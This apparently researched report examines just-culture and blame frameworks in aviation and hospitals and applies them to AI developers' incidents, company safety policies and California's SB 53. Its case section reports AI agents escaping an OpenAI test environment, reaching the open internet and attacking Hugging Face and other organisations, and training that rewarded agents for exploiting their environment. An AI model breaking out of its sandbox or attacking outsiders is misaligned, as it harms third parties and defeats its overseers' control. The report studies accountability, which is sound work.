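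HFACS classifies what contributed to an accident, not who deserves punishment, so its results don't validate Reason's tree or Marx's algorithm. They do suggest that training helps and that the blame tools could be tested in a similar way. Researchers could give several trained panels the same case files and compare their verdicts. To test for outcome bias, they could tell half the panels that the patient died and the other half that a colleague caught the error in time. Under Reason's and Marx's methods, the two halves should reach the same verdicts.

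Until somebody does this, the share of acts that organisations find blameless can't confirm that the tools work. In his foreword to GAIN's guide, Reason supports his estimate that ten per cent of acts are culpable with "general indications" from aviation organisations that had begun sorting acts by culpability. If the panels at Cromie's sites started from different levels of discipline, they would probably have found different percentages for the same acts.

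### Hospitals that said yes

Edwards (2018) carried out the largest test of whether adopting a just culture changes anything, and reported it in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety in US hospitals*. He combined a questionnaire to hospitals, the staff survey on safety culture run by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and Hospital Compare, the government's public quality ratings. Of the 270 hospitals that responded, 211 had adopted a just culture.

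HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals* reports that more than half of the hospitals saw a positive effect from adopting a just culture, while 27 per cent saw no apparent effect. But Edwards found no improvement in the staff survey's score for non-punitive response to error, which reflects whether staff think mistakes are held against them. He also found no link between adoption and the quality ratings.

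Edwards also looked at clinical peer review, in which doctors assess one another's cases. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), peer review had no more impact in hospitals with a just culture than in those without. The peer review process was somewhat better, however, in a group of 33 hospitals whose respondents rated the effect of just culture as strongly positive. A just culture may work when hospitals take it seriously, but it is equally possible that well-run hospitals do most things well, or that some respondents rate everything highly.

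The study can't distinguish these explanations because it compares hospitals at one time, not before and after adoption. Only 59 of the hospitals had not adopted a just culture, so a modest difference would be hard to detect. Public ratings also cover much that is unrelated to how a hospital treats staff who make mistakes.

The largest problem is that a hospital can "adopt" a just culture by buying an algorithm and training its managers, and still dismiss the next nurse who makes a serious error, as Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having "Just Cultures?"* (2018) describes chief executives who endorse the idea but keep blaming and firing people for errors that come from the system. Edwards's results are therefore decent evidence that announcing a just culture doesn't remove the fear of blame, but much weaker evidence about hospitals where staff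 have seen managers put it into practice.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues summarise two reviews of the research. Barkell and Stockton-Snyder found little empirical evidence on the use and benefits of just culture in healthcare, and Murray and colleagues found that most of the published work was theoretical. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues also cite Stretton, who concluded from surveys and individual cases that the changes hospitals make are rather superficial and more symbolic than real.

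### Restorative practice, as its supporters see it

Studies of restorative practice, which starts from who was hurt and what they need, are more favourable. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite research by Marrée, who found that restorative practice increased safety, improved relations between patients and carers, and left people more satisfied with how organisations handled incidents. Flores found that two programmes using community-building circles improved relationships and made people feel safer speaking up. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues also cite data showing that honesty with patients costs less than denial and lawsuits, but hospitals can be honest with patients without adopting the rest of the restorative process.

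Their own 2024 paper asks what has to be in place for restorative practice to succeed. They studied seven cases, five from the Dutch armed forces, one from a hospital and one from an airline, and found eight conditions that helped or hindered it:

- how leaders first responded
- what response the organisation expected of its leaders
- whether leaders considered any view except their own
- whether people could be "tough on content, soft on relationships"
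- attention from the public and media
- attention from regulators or courts
- whether anyone acknowledged the "second victim"
- whether people could disclose everything safely

In one successful case, a baby with several serious conditions died after a second operation, and the parents, dissatisfied with the hospital's explanations, threatened to sue. The hospital offered them a conversation with a retired surgeon who had no connection to the hospital or the baby's treatment. He answered their questions, and they came to accept the death as a plausible outcome of the care. The surgical team didn't take part, so this was more an honest explanation from someone the parents had reason to believe than a reconciliation. A hospital could offer such a conversation whatever its disciplinary policy.

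Two of the paper's three authors had observed or facilitated the cases they analysed, and one of them had chaired many of the airline's flight replays. The third, Dekker, devised the restorative approach. People who have sat through a painful meeting between colleagues can describe things that an outsider couldn't learn from a questionnaire, but their closeness makes it harder for them to judge whether the meeting worked. The paper also reports disappointments. A Dutch pilot regained his colleagues' trust at a squadron meeting, but an earlier study of the meeting concluded that the restoration was only partial, partly because the organisation remained mostly punitive.

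The paper presents its conditions as a hypothesis for others to test. Seven cases are enough to suggest a hypothesis, but without a comparison group they can't show that the people involved recovered better than they would have after an ordinary disciplinary process. The paper also doesn't measure whether the organisations had fewer incidents afterwards.

### Fewer accidents?

GAIN's guide repeats an estimate that every major fatal accident follows as many as several hundred unreported incidents that, if properly investigated, might have revealed the problem in time to prevent the accident. Dekker adds that fear of blame may itself cause errors, citing research in which anxiety about being held to account distracted people from their main task. Both ideas are plausible, but neither is supported by a count of accidents avoided.

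Reason reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident was 1 in 260,000 on the world's worst airlines and 1 in 11 million on the best, a 42-fold difference, although airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He grants that national and company resources play a part but thinks safety culture probably accounts for "the lion's share" of the difference. That is a guess, since he doesn't measure culture at any of these airlines. Richer countries also have better airports, stricter inspectors and newer aircraft, and just culture is only one part of safety culture as he defines it.

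An effect on accidents would be hard to detect even in a careful study, because accidents are so rare. If an airline that expects one fatal accident every ten years halved its risk by introducing a just culture, its chance of a decade without a fatal accident would rise from about 37 per cent to about 61 per cent. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that the policy worked, and a crash would not show that it had failed. Researchers would need to combine data from many airlines over many years, or count serious incidents in flight-recorder data.

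The grades below apply to the evidence, and the last column gives what would most improve it.

| Claim | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting people who report brings in more reports | Supported in aviation, as part of a package with confidentiality and sometimes a duty to report | A scheme that changed only the rule on discipline |
| Prosecuting people reduces reporting | Suggestive | LVNL's yearly counts, and the same counts from countries where prosecutions had no visible effect |
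| Trained panels reach the same verdict with the same tool | Untested, though the nearest studies found substantial differences | Several panels judging identical files, with and without a bad outcome |
| Announcing a just culture makes staff less afraid of blame | Suggestive evidence against, from American hospitals | Staff surveys before and after, with a record of whom each hospital disciplined |
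| Restorative practice helps people recover and work together again | Suggestive, often from people involved in the work | Independent follow-up, with a comparison group |
| A just culture leads to fewer accidents | Untested | Incident rates from flight recorders or patient records, across many organisations |

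## What have AI developers done when staff missed or broke a safety step?

Edwards's survey of American hospitals suggested that announcing a just culture doesn't remove the fear of blame. Staff at AI companies can likewise judge a promise of fairness only by what their employer does when something goes wrong, and there have been several such cases since 2024.

Companies rarely publish disciplinary decisions, so much of the record comes from press statements, anonymous employees and people who lost their jobs. The cases below are the closest available to a company disciplining someone for skipping an evaluation, though no company in them said publicly that it had done so. They range from an accidental upload to the dismissal of three safety researchers.

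### An accidental release at Anthropic

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular coding tool. When the company uploaded the tool to NPM, a platform where developers share software, it should have included only the finished version that computers run (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). It apparently included the original code as well, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, so competitors could study how the tool worked.

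An Anthropic spokesperson called the leak of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promised measures to prevent another. Boris Cherny, an engineer on Claude Code, confirmed that a developer had made the error and that no tool had malfunctioned. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, quotes him as saying that "it's never an individual's fault" and that the cause is "the process, the culture, or the infra" (infrastructure). Blameless post-mortems rest on the same attitude, which was harder to maintain here than in most outages because people quickly copied the code to servers beyond Anthropic's control and nobody could reverse the release.

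Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them.

The disagreement matters because a shortcut would make this a violation instead of a slip or lapse. A panel would then need to know whether the developer understood the safeguard, why they bypassed it and whether colleagues did the same. Paz was judging from outside, so Anthropic was in a much better position to know whether anyone took a shortcut. But if its denial is correct and the normal safeguards were in place, they allowed half a million lines of secret code to go out. Paz made a similar point when he said that large companies usually require several checks before a release and that Anthropic didn't seem to have them.

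An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic had removed it. Under the "has made" version of the substitution test, this earlier leak counts in the individual developer's favour, unless the same person was responsible for both. But the company had a year to make the error harder to repeat, so the earlier leak counts against it.

Cherny's "never" goes further than Reason or Marx would, because an engineer who knew a release was dangerous and sent it out anyway would be at fault, however poor the process. His statement is a reasonable description of a packaging error, and a team that hears it has less reason to hide the next error. Neither Nolan nor Engineer's Codex mentions any discipline, and Anthropic didn't describe the new measures in its statement to Fortune.

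The case is only a partial guide to how Anthropic would treat a missed safety evaluation. The company said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data, so Anthropic bore most of the loss itself and was free to forgive it. A skipped evaluation mostly puts people outside the company at risk, and they have no say in whether it forgives the employee.

### Two unapproved changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers, had a new line telling it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI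 chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

Babuschkin said the employee meant well, but not whether a rule required them to ask. If there was no such rule, the employee violated nothing, and xAI had let one person alter a public chatbot unchecked. If there was one, it matters whether anyone had taught it to the newcomer. Saying that an employee hasn't absorbed the culture comes close to admitting that nobody taught them the rule, and Reason largely excused the Clapham technician because he hadn't been taught.

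Mentioning OpenAI did nothing to prevent another such change, but it implied that the fault came from a rival company and helped colleagues guess who the employee was. Babuschkin also said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should". He was partly right, since outsiders caught the change only because xAI lets users read the prompt. But a system that relies on customers to notice an unapproved change has no check before release.

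xAI had another such incident three months later. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the names of a streaming service. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said the change violated its internal policies and core values, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process.

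This sounds more serious than the February change, because getting round a review is usually deliberate. Yet xAI said less about the person, giving no motive and not saying what had happened to them. Without a motive, outsiders can't tell whether this was a badly judged attempt to help, a reckless act or sabotage, which call for very different responses.

xAI's response to the system was much better the second time. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where the public can follow and comment on each alteration, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. The February explanation, with its emphasis on one person's background, may have delayed these changes. It is also possible that xAI introduced the review process in response to the February incident and then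 found that someone could get round it.

In both cases the public has only xAI's word that one employee acted alone. The February instruction protected the company's owner from criticism, so xAI had an obvious interest in that explanation. It may still be true, but Dekker would ask who has the power to say what happened.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the safety testing into a single week. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the leadership's launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

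OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team, whom the Post didn't name, said the team had completed every test on a compressed timeline. The team member called this "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

These statements are compatible. A team can run every required test and still have too little time to look into a strange result or repeat a doubtful one. If that is what happened, the testers violated nothing, and reviewers using Reason's tree would clear them almost at once. The choice of date is the act worth examining, and reviewers would not find it by asking which test was missing. A safety framework that lists the tests but sets no minimum time for them allows this to happen.

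The party invitations suggest, but don't prove, that some people at OpenAI treated the tests as a formality. A company can cancel a party, and OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's voice feature to the autumn for further safety tests. The Decoder doesn't say whether anyone on the safety team asked for another week. If someone asked and a manager refused, the refusal should be judged in the same way as the hangar supervisor's silence about missing inspections. If nobody asked, OpenAI needed to find out why.

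### The people behind an attack "no human directed"

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said a combination of its models had driven the incident and promised to review it with its safety committees. In August, OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

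As far as anyone has reported, that is an accurate description of the attack, but it leaves out the decisions people made about the test. They chose to run the models with their usual refusals of hacking requests reduced, and they decided how closely to watch the models and whether to continue when something looked wrong.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August covers some of these decisions. The company admitted that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of security and of alignment, meaning that the models didn't behave as their makers intended. OpenAI was more open than Vanderbilt was after Charlene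 Murphey's death, letting two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records and publish their own findings.

A month later, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed senior executives months before the attack to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. OpenAI had not mentioned this. The executives answered that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the version of the report carried by The Straits Times. The employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

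Reason's method requires someone to judge each act, even when "systemic failure" is a fair description of many small failures. The table lists the human decisions that have become public and what a panel would need to know about them.

| Decision | What is public | What a panel would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the e-mails | Executives put the release schedule first | What risk they understood after reading them, and what they did about monitoring |
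| Responding to the first signs | In late May a team saw models reaching the open internet from the test environment | Whom the team told, and whether it could stop the tests |
| Continuing the evaluation | An alert in June did not stop it | Who received the alert, and what they thought it meant |
| Designing the training | It sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | Whether anyone noticed, and whether comparable developers would have |

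The details of the May and June decisions come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's report contains almost nothing about how its employees reasoned at the time, although Reason, Marx and Dekker all consider that essential.

The executives' reply deserves the closest look, because people who have read a warning are harder to excuse than people who missed an alert. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, was too quick when he called, on the day the story appeared, for OpenAI to replace its management. The employees warned about poor monitoring, and an executive could have accepted that point without imagining that the models would attack another company. Large firms also receive many internal warnings, and the correct ones stand out more in hindsight than they did at the time. A panel would want to see the whole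 exchange and anything the executives did afterwards that the two employees didn't know about.

Even so, the reply as reported didn't dispute the warning. It gave the launch date, which the executives controlled, as the reason for going ahead. Thiokol's managers at least faced an unhappy customer. The engineers who ran the tests could fairly plead pressure from above, but that pressure came from the people who wrote the reply.

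OpenAI employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. The source is 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. The employees' account doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the e-mails, but it narrows down who could have changed the monitoring, which explanations that focus on systems tend to leave open.

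### When every laboratory has the same problem

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which tests reached outsiders, according to 凤凰网. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Misconfiguration is a human failure, but the term doesn't identify the kind. Someone may have entered a wrong setting, misunderstood how the test environment worked, or knowingly skipped a required check.

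On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, based on an AFP dispatch, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous technology without the necessary safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations. The hardest part to prove will probably be that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the two employees' e-mails are the obvious evidence for it.

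OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out his company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The owner of the T.J. Hooper made much the same argument about radios. Common practice is good evidence that OpenAI's engineers were not unusually careless, and it should protect most of them from blame, but it is a weaker defence for the company. If watching a dangerous test closely was an affordable precaution, and OpenAI's own staff had asked for it, failing to do so isn't made reasonable because other laboratories also lost control of their tests.

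OpenAI has changed a good deal since July. It paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, accepting delays after having put the schedule first, and built new monitors. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead when OpenAI replayed it. This was an easy test, since OpenAI developed the monitors after the attack.

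The public accounts mention no discipline for anyone who answered the e-mails or let the evaluation run on. If there was none, that could be a sound decision, provided OpenAI concluded that staff had made understandable errors in a bad system. Outsiders can't tell whether it reached that conclusion or never considered the question. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with material already public, so the answer may first come out in court.

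### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. These are the only dismissals to become public in any of these cases, and they had nothing to do with a skipped test.

The dismissals followed a press leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Its investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood who had helped METR analyse the attack. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything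 to reporters. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It referred to a significant breach of trust beyond anything they had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes."

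The researchers call the stated reason a pretext. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ.

| Researcher | What OpenAI objected to, as the researcher tells it | The researcher's answer |
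|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | He was the technical contact for METR's inquiry and believed he was within the company's norms |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove it, opened the message by mistake and reported it at once |

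By Wang's account, she made a slip that a fault in the system made possible, had already tried to get the fault corrected, and reported herself. If that account is complete, none of the three methods would support dismissing her for the slip. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

The judgment in Korbak's case, as with any violation in Reason's tree, depends on the quality of the rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear. In their open letter, the researchers replied that the investigation of the attack was unprecedented and that the company was writing its procedures as it went. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the firings. A panel could check the rule fairly easily by asking how other staff had communicated with METR that summer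 and whether anyone had told them to stop.

The disappearing messages prove little by themselves, because both a leaker and someone following what Korbak calls a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley would want them. But they removed the evidence that might have cleared him, and an employer trying to trace a serious leak could reasonably find that worrying.

Other points count in OpenAI's favour. A developer has good reason to guard the internal design of its models, and even Anthropic excluded "model architectures" when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so its silence doesn't prove that it has nothing to report. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, the company said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that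 the mishandling went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The researchers had already criticised OpenAI openly, and the company says it championed their voices.

Still, nobody outside OpenAI can check its claim of repeated misconduct. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave him no details of what he had said or when. If that is right, he couldn't have answered the charge even in private. Dekker and Breakey's procedural justice is useful here because it doesn't require knowing who is telling the truth. OpenAI could be right about all three researchers and still have treated them unfairly, by withholding the particulars or allowing no independent appeal.

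### Who decides what counts as good faith?

Anthropic's response to the Claude Code leak looks far gentler than OpenAI's to the suspected leak about Astra, but Anthropic thought a developer had made an error, while OpenAI thought employees had chosen to break a rule. Both responses are consistent with forgiving honest mistakes. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a mistake was honest, and OpenAI made that decision about people who had been criticising it.

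This would matter just as much for a skipped evaluation. An engineer who discovers that her team left out a test has to guess whether OpenAI would see her as having made a good-faith mistake, knowing what happened to the three researchers. If the team's outside evaluator asks about the test, she also has to guess whether answering frankly counts as mishandling information. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but Reason's specialists in aviation reporting warned about this effect.

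OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two years later, staff and management still disagreed about what employees may discuss with outside experts.

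The three researchers asked OpenAI to settle this with rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI's statement of 9 October supported outside assessment in general terms but contained no such rules.

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that warranted firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. They asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply was publicly known by late November.

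On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the terms that Apollo published, it can't publish what staff tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An employee who tells an assessor about a skipped test can't be sure that the finding will become public, and still has no published rule that protects her for mentioning it.

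## What do company policies and laws say about a skipped safety step?

Several AI developers now publish rules about reporting safety problems, and lawmakers in America and Europe have added others. For example, a published rule is meant to protect an OpenAI employee who reports a skipped test to the company's own compliance team. These rules cover people who report a skipped step in much more detail than people who skip one.

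### "Corrective action" at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lets staff report a suspected breach of it anonymously or under their own names, and choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect reporters from retaliation and update its board every quarter on all such reports, including any it couldn't substantiate.

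If investigators substantiate a report, Anthropic will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The framework has no more specific provision for whoever skipped the step, and the phrase could cover dismissing an engineer, rewriting a checklist or running the missing test. "Proportional" implies a scale, but Anthropic doesn't define it. Defining one may not be enough, since Marx criticised the Texas hospital's points scheme, which was also a scale.

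Some of the detail may be in other documents. Anthropic's log of changes to the framework (2026) describes a separate policy on reporting non-compliance. Since February 2026, that policy has let employees ask informally whether something would break the rules, which should help a team that is unsure whether it may drop a test. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that an earlier version covered only breaches of the framework and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Those policies presumably include Anthropic's disciplinary rules.

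The framework also has no procedure for granting a waiver in advance. The nearest equivalent is a requirement that Anthropic either keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, or report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. That is better than hiding them, but a reader months later can't easily tell whether someone with authority approved a deviation beforehand or a team missed a step and explained it afterwards.

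When Anthropic revised the framework in October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had not met the letter of the old version. These included a round of evaluations that was three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic didn't blame anyone, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

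This is a reasonable response to a three-day delay, and a panel using Reason's tree might well have called the three-month rule unworkable. But Anthropic itself decided that its breach posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the rule. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings in a similar way. Anthropic at least published its reasoning, so outsiders could object.

### Intention as the dividing line at OpenAI

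OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the detailed procedure for reporting problems, and it comes closer than Anthropic's framework to distinguishing blameless from culpable conduct.

OpenAI separates misconduct from AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct includes "intentional violations" of its policies on developing, testing or using AI safely. In misconduct cases, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, and the first listed example is non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework. The compliance team checks whether the right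 people made the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI doesn't consider this review a formal investigation.

A forgotten test would therefore normally be treated as a safety concern and not a disciplinary matter, while a test that a team deliberately dropped could be misconduct. This protects people who make slips and lapses better than anything in Anthropic's framework. But intention is a crude criterion, and European aviation's phrase "wilful violations" has the same problem. Suppose an engineer knows that the rules require a new run of a test, but believes that last month's results are good enough. Marx would coach her, but under OpenAI's definition she has committed the same kind of misconduct as a colleague who dropped the test to earn a bonus.

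Someone also has to choose between the two procedures before knowing the facts. If the compliance team treats a missing test result as a safety concern, nobody may formally ask whether anyone skipped the test on purpose.

OpenAI also counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct, even unintentional ones. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so an engineer's honest lapse could put the company in breach of the law. On a literal reading, OpenAI's wording might make that lapse misconduct. OpenAI probably doesn't mean this, since the breach would be the company's and not the engineer's.

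OpenAI doesn't require a breach of confidentiality to be intentional to count as misconduct either. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels", the kind of conduct it gave as its reason for dismissing the three safety researchers. An employee who accidentally breaks a secrecy rule therefore can't point to the word "intentional", as they could with a safety rule, and has to rely on the investigator's judgment.

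In its policy, OpenAI commits to acknowledging a report within two business days and giving the reporter an update within 30 days. AIWI welcomed these commitments but found it unclear whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI makes only a general promise of fairness to the person under investigation, and it doesn't describe a jury of peers or an appeal. It checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but the manager who agrees on the discipline could be the one who set the launch date.

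### Twelve frameworks compared

The largest comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI. The researchers scored twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and reviewed one another's scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

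The criteria on risk culture, which cover topics such as training and safety drills, produced some of the lowest scores, with eight of the twelve companies getting 10 per cent or less. NVIDIA did best with 75 per cent, for building risk awareness into engineers' daily work and holding regular drills. Scores varied far more on whether staff can speak up. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent because both let staff report non-compliance anonymously. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent, OpenAI 25 per cent, and almost all the others 10 per cent or less.

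These scores only measure what companies wrote in one document. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down because its framework didn't commit to non-retaliation, but OpenAI makes that commitment in a separate policy. They scored an Anthropic framework from May 2025 that the company has since rewritten. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. A high score doesn't guarantee that a company will follow its framework either. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of tests and risks, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

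The table combines the two companies' own texts with the clauses that Stelling and colleagues report for the other four.

| Company | Reporting a breach | Final say on a release | The person who skipped the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anonymous or named; no retaliation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Corrective action", undefined |
| OpenAI | Anonymous or named; no retaliation | Company leadership, though the board can reverse it | Possible discipline for intentional violations |
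| Microsoft | Existing company channels; anonymous if preferred; no retaliation | Designated senior executives | No clause reported |
| xAI | Whistleblower protection, including for some reports to government | Vague | No clause reported |
| Google DeepMind | Little or nothing | An "appropriate governance function" | No clause reported |
| Meta | Little or nothing | A leadership team | No clause reported |

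The third column matters for waivers because someone must have the authority to grant them. Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils, and the current one uses the phrase in the table instead. If a senior colleague told an engineer there that a test could wait, the engineer would have trouble telling from the framework whether that colleague had the authority to decide that.

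### When a rival has already released

Launch pressure often comes from news that a competitor has released a similar model, and several companies' frameworks give such releases some weight. Google DeepMind may consider how much its model would add to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so if a competitor released an equally dangerous model, Meta's could fall below the threshold.

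Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. The revised framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI's own safeguards stay more protective.

Anthropic has explained the change most fully. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. If this argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

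That approval requirement matters for deciding who is to blame. These clauses let a company's leaders decide, under stated conditions, that a rival's release has changed what is safe enough, but they don't let a team decide that by itself the week before a launch. An engineer who drops a test because a competitor has shipped has a reason her leaders might accept, but she has broken the rule unless they made the decision.

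### Fines for companies

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. The penalty falls on the company, and the act creates no fine for an engineer who skips a test or an executive who tells her to skip it.

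This spares staff the kind of prosecution that RaDonda Vaught faced. It also means that when an executive knowingly puts a launch ahead of a required test, the shareholders pay. $1 million is a small sum for these companies, since the act's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

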